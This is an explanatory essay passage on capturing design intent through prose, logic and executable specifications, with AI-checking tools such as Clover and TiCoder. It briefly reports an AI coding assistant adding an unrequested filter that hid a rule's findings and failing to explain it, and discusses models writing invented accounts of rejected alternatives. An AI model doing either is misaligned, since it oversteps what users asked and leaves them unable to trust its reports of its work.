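For two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 knots, tau is 30 seconds. If they are half a nautical mile apart but closing at 30 knots, tau is 60 seconds, so a rule that used tau alone would treat this case as less urgent. The next entry explains this weakness and changes the boundary to allow for it. The program could apply both rules without either explanation, but someone trying to simplify it might remove the second rule as unnecessary.

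At level 3, a formal table defines when TCAS should stop treating an aircraft as a threat, for example because it is on the ground. Some conditions depend on whether the aircraft's altitude reports have been lost, meaning that no valid report has arrived for six seconds. The formal notation specifies the six seconds exactly, but any reason for choosing six has to be written elsewhere. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes the approach behind an early version of this notation. According to *TCAS specification*, a University of Washington course document, the formal version was about 400 pages long, and the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted it as official.

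The prose at level 1 can also be vague. One safety limit says that TCAS may reverse an instruction it has already displayed only in "extremely rare" cases. Leveson calls this phrase vague and untestable, and she found no definition of it in the documents she had. The next limit is precise, and forbids a reversal in the last four seconds before the aircraft are closest. Both limits are written in the same kind of English, which allows this precision but doesn't require it.

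Leveson wrote levels 1 and 2 after the original formal model, as an experiment to find out whether such a specification was feasible. So the TCAS example is good evidence that people can put this knowledge on paper. It isn't evidence that busy designers would do so during a project, or that later engineers would make fewer mistakes because of it. (In Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, the same structure serves for a robot.)

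### Assumptions about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained why assumptions deserve a place of their own in a 1997 paper on requirements engineering. They separated statements about how the world is, whatever machine people build, from statements about how people want the world to be. A description of the machine has to bridge the two. For TCAS, a simplified version of the argument would be:

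```
machine:      when tau gets too small, display "climb" or "descend"
world:        both aircraft report their altitude correctly;
              the pilot follows the instruction in time;
              the other aircraft makes no abrupt move that defeats it
requirement:  the two aircraft pass at a safe distance
```

The machine's behaviour guarantees the requirement only if the statements about the world are true. If someone writes the behaviour, the statements and the requirement in logic, a verifier can check that the behaviour and the statements together imply the requirement, which it couldn't do with the program alone. But it can't check whether pilots follow the instruction.

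Whether a statement is a fact or a wish can also depend on who is reading it. One assumption in the TCAS specification is that all aircraft have operating transponders. Designers treat this as a fact, although they also list the lack of protection against aircraft without transponders as a limitation. Leveson wants aviation authorities to enforce the assumption, so for them it is a requirement. The formula would be the same in both cases, so something outside it, like the words `requires` and `ensures` in Dafny, has to mark which role it plays.

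Assumptions about people can also become false while the text stays the same. Pilots can turn off the instructions to climb or descend and see only the positions of other aircraft. The designers assumed that pilots would do this when landing on parallel runways, where aircraft come close anyway. Leveson points out that people gradually find new uses for automation, some dangerous, so the entry links to a procedure for auditing what pilots actually do.

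### Can logic record a reason?

In 1970 the design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz proposed the issue-based information system, a way to record the reasons for decisions. People write down a question, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each. For the storage room, the question is which material to use, the answers are steel and timber, and the arguments concern rot and price. Timber, the cheaper option, stays in the record even if it is rejected. Software can store the links between questions, answers and arguments, and can list unanswered questions, but the arguments themselves are in prose.

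Goal models formalize more of the structure. A designer might divide the goal "prevent midair collisions" into "detect aircraft on a collision course" and "warn the pilot in time". If these goals are written in temporal logic, a tool may be able to check that the two smaller ones guarantee the larger one. An engineer who asks why TCAS has to warn the pilot in time can then follow the link to the larger goal. The model won't show why the device warns a pilot instead of steering the aircraft itself, unless someone entered that alternative too.

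Other methods work out which arguments survive the objections to them. In the best-known version, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, each argument is a point and each objection is an arrow from one point to another:

```
A:  Use steel, because timber might rot.
B:  The room is dry, so timber won't rot.      (objects to A)
C:  The roof leaked last winter.               (objects to B)
```

There is no objection to C, so we accept C and reject B. With B rejected, we can accept A again. If someone adds "The owner has since mended the roof" as an objection to C, we reject C, accept B and reject A. A program can repeat this for a large collection of arguments whenever anyone adds to it, which most prose records don't allow.

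But the program uses only the arrows, so it would give the same result whatever A, B and C were about. People have to judge whether the roof really leaked, whether a leak is a good objection to B, and whether anyone has left out an argument. Reasons can therefore be formalized only in part, namely the connections between them.

### Priorities and confidence as numbers

Some priorities are easy to write in a formal language because a short list captures them completely. When several cockpit warnings occur at once, the TCAS specification ranks wind shear first, ground proximity second and TCAS third.

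Trade-offs are harder to record. A more sensitive TCAS setting gives more protection but also more unnecessary alerts. The code can contain the chosen setting, but a reader can't tell from the number how many unnecessary alerts the designers would accept to prevent one collision, or whether they ever discussed the trade-off in those terms.

Leveson also describes a study for NASA in which engineers turned such judgements into numbers to compare hundreds of possible designs for human space exploration. Experts rated how severe each hazard was and how well the engineers could reduce it. For the hazard of a nuclear reactor overheating on a planet's surface, for example, doing without nuclear power got a high rating because it removed the hazard. A backup power supply got the lowest rating because it would only reduce the damage. A program then combined the ratings into a score for each design.

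Leveson concedes that reducing everything to a number is "clearly not ideal", but the engineers couldn't study hundreds of designs closely and needed a shorter list. She is much more critical of attempts to estimate the likelihood of an accident in a new system that doesn't exist yet, which in most cases amount to "pulling numbers out of the air".

Probabilistic programs are the main formal way to write down uncertainty. They contain random quantities, and software works out how likely each result is. Here is one for the beam with twelve hooks:

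```python
loads = [normal(40, 5) for hook in range(12)]    # kilograms
too_heavy = sum(loads) > 520
```

Each load is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 40 kilograms and a standard deviation of 5. The total exceeds 520 kilograms about 1% of the time. This program treats the loads as independent, so a heavy load on one hook tends to be offset by a light load on another. If all the sacks come from the same delivery, the loads may all be heavy or light together, and the probability of exceeding 520 kilograms rises to about 25%.

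The program specifies the uncertainty in each load exactly, but it doesn't include the engineer's confidence that the hooks are independent. She could add a probability for that too, and someone could then ask where it came from. "I'm fairly sure the hooks are independent" is much vaguer, but it may be the better record if she has no basis for choosing between 70% and 90%.

### Knowledge that its holder can't state

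In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur considered the most important product of programming to be the programmers' own understanding, which he called a "theory". Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur argued that all three abilities go beyond anything in the documentation.

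His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several of its major proposals it overlooked facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the second compiler without the first group's guidance, and about ten years later their additions had made the original structure useless.

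Naur's example doesn't support his conclusion that recovering the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". The notes discussed the neglected facilities at length, so the first group had put that knowledge into words, and the second group didn't use it. The first group could also explain the better solution once it saw a bad one. A more modest conclusion is that experts can answer many questions that they wouldn't have thought to answer in advance.

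Naur's deeper argument was that to change a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could reduce this sense of similarity to criteria, just as nobody could for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Polanyi had also used the example of faces, and in 1966 he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

Computers have since learned to recognize faces from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. That supports Naur's view that the criteria are hard to state, but it counts against his claim that this kind of knowledge is inseparable from human beings. An engineer who feels that a span is too long but can't say why could still sort 500 drawings into good and bad. A model trained on the sorted drawings might imitate her judgement fairly well. It would run as code, but its weights wouldn't show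 a reviewer the reasons for the judgement. A formal specification is the least suitable medium for such knowledge, because someone has to state a criterion before anyone can write it in logic.

### Intent debt

In 2026 Storey gave the name *intent debt* to missing or outdated records of the goals, limits and reasons that should guide changes to a piece of software. One sign is that people gradually forget limits, such as privacy rules, that only a few of them ever knew. Another is that AI agents make changes that are technically correct but don't serve the software's goals.

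Neither problem is new, but Storey argues that generated code makes both more urgent. Programmers who write code by hand express some of their intent in its names and structure, while generated code may need a separate record of that intent. She recommends recording each important decision when it is made, along with the reason and the rejected alternatives, because these can be impossible to recover later.

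In *The Intent Debt*, Osmani (2026) calls intent debt the one kind of debt that AI agents can't reduce for their users. This is true of reasons that nobody recorded, since an agent could only guess at them, but an agent could collect goals that people discussed in messages and meetings. Storey mentions tools that already try to do this.

Storey also reports that some practitioners hold the opposite view, that it doesn't matter how a program came to be as it is because people can reconstruct whatever they need to know. That is plausible for a question such as how the program sorts its records, but much less so for a limit that comes from outside the program. Suppose the code deletes customers' records after 30 days because a contract requires it. A programmer who sees only the number might change it to 60 to make debugging easier, and every test could still pass if someone updated the expected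 number too.

### Reasons composed after the choice

A model that makes a design can also write down the reasons for it. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, a designer describes trying to get such reasons from an AI coding assistant. The designer had asked for a simple rule to detect a pattern in code, and later noticed an unfamiliar constant. It belonged to an elaborate filter that the assistant had added unasked and that hid some of the rule's findings. When the designer asked why it did such things, the assistant never gave a clear answer. This is one person's experience, and a clear answer might not have been better evidence of the assistant's reasons, since models' explanations often leave out what influenced them.

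People also compose reasons afterwards, and some engineers have defended the practice. David Parnas and Paul Clements argued in 1986 that no real project proceeds in a fully rational order, because designers learn things late and make mistakes. They still wanted designers to write the documents that a rational process would have produced. Mathematicians similarly publish a tidy proof instead of the route by which they found it. Readers of a design document mostly want to know why the design is good, and the real history would distract them.

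This defence covers some of what a model might write. For example, whether "Timber might rot in a damp room" is true doesn't depend on who wrote it or when. The sentence will also be useful to an engineer who finds that the roof has been mended and wonders whether timber would now be suitable.

It doesn't cover claims about what happened. Parnas and Clements also wanted designers to record which alternatives they had rejected and why. A model can produce a convincing list of rejected materials whether or not it considered any of them. If the record includes "We tried a timber beam, but it sagged too much", the next engineer may not test timber. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence from the time, such as the calculation for the timber beam.

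If the model writes its explanation in a new session and sees only the finished design, it has no better access to the original reasons than any other reader of the code. If a program contains the number 1,200, the model might guess that this is twice the top speed of an airliner. That guess would be right for TCAS, but a wrong guess about another number could sound just as plausible.

A reviewer can test whether a stated reason is a useful guide by removing the condition it cites and running the task again. Suppose the model's stated reason for choosing steel is that the room is damp. If it still chooses steel in nine runs out of ten when the brief describes a dry room, damp probably doesn't decide the choice. This doesn't show what happened in the first run, but it does suggest that mending a leaking roof wouldn't change the recommendation.

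A reason written before the choice may still be an excuse for a choice the model was already likely to make, but people can at least object to it in time. If the note about the leaking roof comes first, the owner can reply before anyone orders the steel that he fixed the roof in March.

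## Can the media be combined so that each covers another's gaps?

One way to combine prose with logic is to allow only English sentences that a program can translate into formulas. Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs and Rolf Schwitter introduced in the 1990s, does this. Its sentences look like ordinary English, but fixed rules give each one a single reading, which a program translates into a form of first-order logic.

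### English with fixed rules

These rules settle several of the ambiguities found in requirements documents. "And" groups before "or", which decides when the alert about unknown aircraft goes off. "It" refers to the latest noun that fits, so in "If a sensor disagrees with a controller then it stops", the controller stops. A reader who doesn't know this rule may still think the sensor stops. Attempto's software can print a paraphrase that shows which reading it used.

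People have to learn to write within the rules, and many natural sentences break them. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) dismisses such systems in a single sentence as having "sacrificed naturalness and failed to scale".

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, asks for much less. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published it in 2009 as a handful of sentence patterns, including these:

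```
When <event>,       the <system> shall <response>.
While <condition>,  the <system> shall <response>.
If <unwanted event>, then the <system> shall <response>.
```

The earlier rule "Open the relief valve when the pressure passes 8 bar" doesn't specify when to close the valve. A writer who has to choose between "when" and "while" may notice this, and write "While the pressure is above 8 bar, the controller shall keep the relief valve open." But the patterns fix only the frame of the sentence. "If the water level stays above 100 metres for more than 4 seconds, then the controller shall shut off the pumps" fits perfectly, and it still doesn't specify whether the mean or the minimum level counts. (NLForge's summaries, with their set fields, restrict prose in a similarly loose way.)

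### Prose and code side by side

Other methods keep the prose and attach formal text to it piece by piece. In *literate programming*, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1984, a programmer writes an essay with pieces of code in it. One tool typesets the essay, and another extracts the code and puts it in the order the compiler needs. The explanation of each piece of code is next to it, but no tool compares the two, so a programmer can change the code and forget to update the explanation.

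Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, applies the idea to statutes. Each passage of the law comes first, followed by the code for that passage, so a lawyer and a programmer can go through them together. The language also copies the way laws are organized. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain, and a later paragraph raises the limit for some married couples. In simplified form, the code does the same:

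```
gain_limit = $250,000
exception, if the couple files jointly and qualifies:
    gain_limit = $500,000
```

In an ordinary program, a programmer would probably merge the two paragraphs into one "if" statement that would not correspond to either one. Catala's designers report that their work on French family benefits uncovered a fault in the official software. That is a single case, and the close attention of lawyers and programmers may have mattered as much as the language.

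A *blueprint* for a Lean proof is a prose proof divided into short numbered statements, each linked to its counterpart in Lean. A graph shows which statements depend on which and how many are finished. In late 2023 Terence Tao and others used a blueprint to formalize a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in about three weeks, with volunteers each taking a small piece. The software can check that the linked Lean statement exists, but a person has to check that it means the same as the prose.

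These links, like those in an intent specification, make careful checking more practical by reducing the job to comparing one short passage with another. But the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study still missed half of the wrong assertions when comparing single assertions with short descriptions.

### Clover's six checks

A machine can do some of the comparison between media. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) takes three versions of a small program: an English description, formal annotations (the preconditions and postconditions) and the code. It accepts the program only if all three agree.

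Clover uses Dafny to check that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the other five checks, GPT-4 is given the code, the annotations or the description and writes one of the other two from it, and Clover compares the result with the original. Dafny tries to prove that two sets of annotations are equivalent, Clover compares two pieces of code on five test inputs, and GPT-4 compares two descriptions.

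Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, and its annotations require the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. If someone deletes the requirement that the result be in the list, the code still passes Dafny's check. But when GPT-4 writes annotations from the program's description alone, it will probably include both requirements, and Dafny then can't prove the two sets of annotations equivalent.

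Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. Each check had ten attempts and passed if any one succeeded. The table shows the share of faulty variants that each check rejected.

| Check | Description wrong | Annotations too weak | Description and annotations too weak | Code and annotations wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code satisfies annotations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
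| Annotations to code | 5% | 27% | 35% | 45% |
| Description to annotations | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Annotations to description | 57% | 22% | 7% | 45% |
| Code to description | 90% | 0% | 72% | 67% |
| Description to code | 62% | 7% | 30% | 92% |

Together the checks rejected all 240 faulty variants. They also rejected 15 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 8 when it had ten, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. The check that uses Dafny to compare annotations rejected the most. GPT-4 was lenient when comparing English descriptions and often overlooked information that only one of them contained.

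Clover also did well on programs that other people had translated into Dafny. Of the 33 it could handle, it accepted 24, all of which were correct. Six of the nine it rejected were faulty.

### Later checkers

Amster and colleagues compare only the requirement and the specification. In their tool, claimcheck, one model translates the specification into English without access to the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. On Dafny contracts, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the defective pairs and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones, an average of 93.1%. A single model given both texts and the same list of things to look for averaged 88.9%.

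When the translating model could see the requirement, claimcheck caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the defective pairs, depending on the formal language. This supports the worry that a translator that can see the requirement will borrow from it.

The advantage of separate calls shrinks as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single informed call did about as well as a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification. Amster and colleagues also cite a study in which translating back did worse than direct comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A model wrote the Lean statements in that study and people labelled them, so the errors were probably more natural than those in claimcheck's benchmark, which come from deliberate edits.

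In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a model to translate Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then compare the two formal versions with Z3. Even after attempts at repair, rules that failed this comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in the English as rules that passed. Agreement between the formal versions is therefore some evidence that the meaning survived, though a separate language model, rather than a lawyer, measured the drift.

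*CASCADE* (2026) looks for inconsistencies between existing code and its documentation. A model writes tests and a second version of the code from the documentation, and the tool uses both to reduce false alarms. About 88% of the inconsistencies it reported on its test set were real. It also found 13 new inconsistencies in widely used open-source projects, and the maintainers fixed ten.

### Asking about one case at a time

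TiCoder asks users about inputs on which candidate programs differ, which brings in information that no translation can supply. It prefers a test that splits the candidates about evenly, because either answer then removes about half of them (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*).

In the user study, each of the 15 participants did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task was to find the one correct program among five suggestions, or say that none was correct. The plain assistant showed all five. Another first asked whether two tests should pass and dropped the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed only the test inputs and asked for the right outputs.

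| Assistant | Correct answers | Reported mental effort and stress (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 45 |
| Should this test pass? | 84% | 28 |
| What should the output be? | 64% | 30 |

The difference between 40% and 64% wasn't statistically significant, and each figure is based on only about 15 answers. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of them as academics. Part of the benefit must also come from having fewer programs left to read.

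One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. If the model had suggested 3, some of the people who approved 0 might have approved that too. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues want users to be able to skip a question.

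In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed to ask a simulated user only 1.7 questions on average to find a test that matched the user's intent on one set of problems, and 1.5 on another. These problems called for short functions, and a user may find it much harder to decide the right output for a whole billing system.

### A specification that runs

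Quint is an executable specification language that sits between prose and code. A Quint specification of the cash machines that share accounts describes the messages they exchange and leaves out the rest of the software. Widder and Moreira check it in three ways.

An *invariant* must hold in every state the system can reach. In the example, the invariant is that nobody may ever withdraw more than an account's starting balance. If the machines can cause an overdraft, Quint prints the sequence of steps that leads to it.

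A system of machines that never pay out money also satisfies this invariant, much as an empty list satisfies a weak specification for sorting. A *witness* guards against this by checking whether something desirable can happen. Quint found a withdrawal in 720 of 10,000 random runs, so the system doesn't satisfy the invariant merely by never paying out.

An *example run* describes one scenario. Two machines each ask for $80 from Alice's $100, a third machine lets only one of them go ahead, and the run must end with $20 in the account on every machine. People who couldn't write the invariant could probably follow the example and object if the result were wrong.

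Random runs can miss a rare overdraft, though Quint can also search exhaustively. The software may differ from the specification, so programmers still have to test it against the specification. Widder and Moreira argue for the method on Quint's own website and give no figures for how many faults it prevents. They expect language models to write the Quint from English, so people have to check that each property matches what the client meant.

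### Documents that steer coding agents

Most developers who want their AI agents to work from a specification write it in structured prose, a practice called *spec-driven development*. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes three forms by how long the specification governs the code. "Spec-first" teams write it to guide the first version of the code and may then let the two diverge. "Spec-anchored" teams maintain both and use tests to keep them aligned. "Spec-as-source" teams edit only the specification and generate the code from it.

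The practice has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. Some tools reuse older ideas. For example, Amazon's Kiro writes its requirements in EARS patterns.

In *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, Zhang and Xia (2026) draw on their work at the consultancy Thoughtworks to make the advocates' case. Before an agent writes any code, the team agrees on a "canvas" with seven parts: requirements, entities, approach, structure, operations, norms and safeguards. The canvas records the reasons and limits that code tends to lose. It stays with the code, and if the program's behaviour has to change, the team changes the canvas first.

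Zhang and Xia's example is a billing system. A customer with a monthly quota of 100,000 tokens has used 90,000 and sends 30,000 more. The first 10,000 are free and the other 20,000 cost $0.01 per thousand, so the bill is $0.20. During review, the team noticed that a bill could lack the name of the AI model it was for. They assume the business has confirmed a default name, so the agent updates the canvas and then the code. Zhang and Xia report a match of about 99% between the finished code and the intent but don't explain how they measured it.

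Agents don't always follow such documents, and they fill any gaps with their own assumptions. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) quotes a practitioner whose team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. In a case study, *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), agents running on a GLM model broke the written type constraints and interfaces more often than agents running on Claude Opus, and developers had to step in.

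More detail doesn't reliably help either. Jin wrote the procedure for a simple mathematics tutor in four increasingly explicit versions and scored how closely models followed each one, from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 on the three most explicit versions. GPT-5 scored 0.90 on the third version but 0.39 on the fourth, which spelled out every action. This was one small task, but it's a reason not to assume that an agent will follow a document because it is thorough.

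Combining the media also gives people more to read. Practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said their agents were more reliable but planning and review took more effort. Many used specifications mainly for new features. Implementation details may help the agent, but they make the document go out of date sooner. Zhang and Xia spread their reviews over six steps because people who get everything at once tend to skim it or approve by default. Each review is smaller, but the total amount of text still grows.

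Zhang and Xia also concede that two developers can write different canvases from the same requirement. An agent can compare the code with the canvas, but in their view only a person can tell whether the canvas still matches what the business wants.

### When every version contains the same mistake

Suppose one model does all the work for the pump controller and takes the client's rule about the water level to mean the minimum level. It writes an EARS sentence, a formal condition, the code and the tests, all based on that reading.

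Every check in this section could now pass while the pumps keep running in the tank with waves. The code satisfies the formal condition. A second copy of the model translates the condition back as "The pumps stop if the level stays above 100 metres for 4 seconds without a break", which sounds just like the client's rule. TiCoder generates no questions because every candidate program behaves the same way.

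Clover's perfect record doesn't cover this case, because Sun and colleagues left out variants in which all three versions change. One reason was that three changed versions that still agree describe a different correct program. That's reasonable in a test of consistency, and they assume that someone has supplied a precise description of the intended program. But a client who wanted the original program still gets the wrong one. Amrollahi and colleagues likewise warn that their two formal versions can match while both are wrong.

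Adding more versions doesn't remove a misreading that all of them share. Suppose 5% of requests contain a phrase that a model always misreads in the same way, and each version also has an independent 5% chance of a careless slip. The chance that three versions all contain a slip is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, so comparing them removes nearly all the slips. The shared misreading remains in 5% of requests, however many versions are compared.

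### What would make the versions independent?

Separate calls keep a model from copying one version into another, and claimcheck shows that this helps, but two copies of a model can still misread the same sentence. Amster and colleagues found that using one model for both translating and judging, rather than two different models, changed scores by at most 1.1 points. But the defects in their benchmark came from edits, not from a model's misunderstanding, so this result gives little reassurance about shared misreadings.

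Using models from different companies should help with errors that only one of them tends to make, but not with errors they share, as in the stutter task. Human programmers also make shared errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities, working separately, had written to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different people get them wrong in similar ways.

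The versions also have to stay separate. SPDD has a command that updates the canvas after someone changes the code. This keeps the canvas current, but if the change contained a mistake, the command may copy it into the canvas, and comparing the two later won't reveal it.

The most useful kind of independence is a separate source of knowledge about what people want. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) lists "independent sources of intent" among the things trustworthy tests need. Bun's old tests were such a source. CASCADE can also benefit from this independence, since the documentation and code it compares may have been written by different people at different times.

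For a new pump controller, the source might be the operator who knows about the waves, provided the operator decides what the pumps should do in a few cases before seeing any model's version. The TiCoder study suggests that people make more mistakes when they supply an answer than when they approve one, so it would be worth asking a second operator and, if the two disagree, finding out why.
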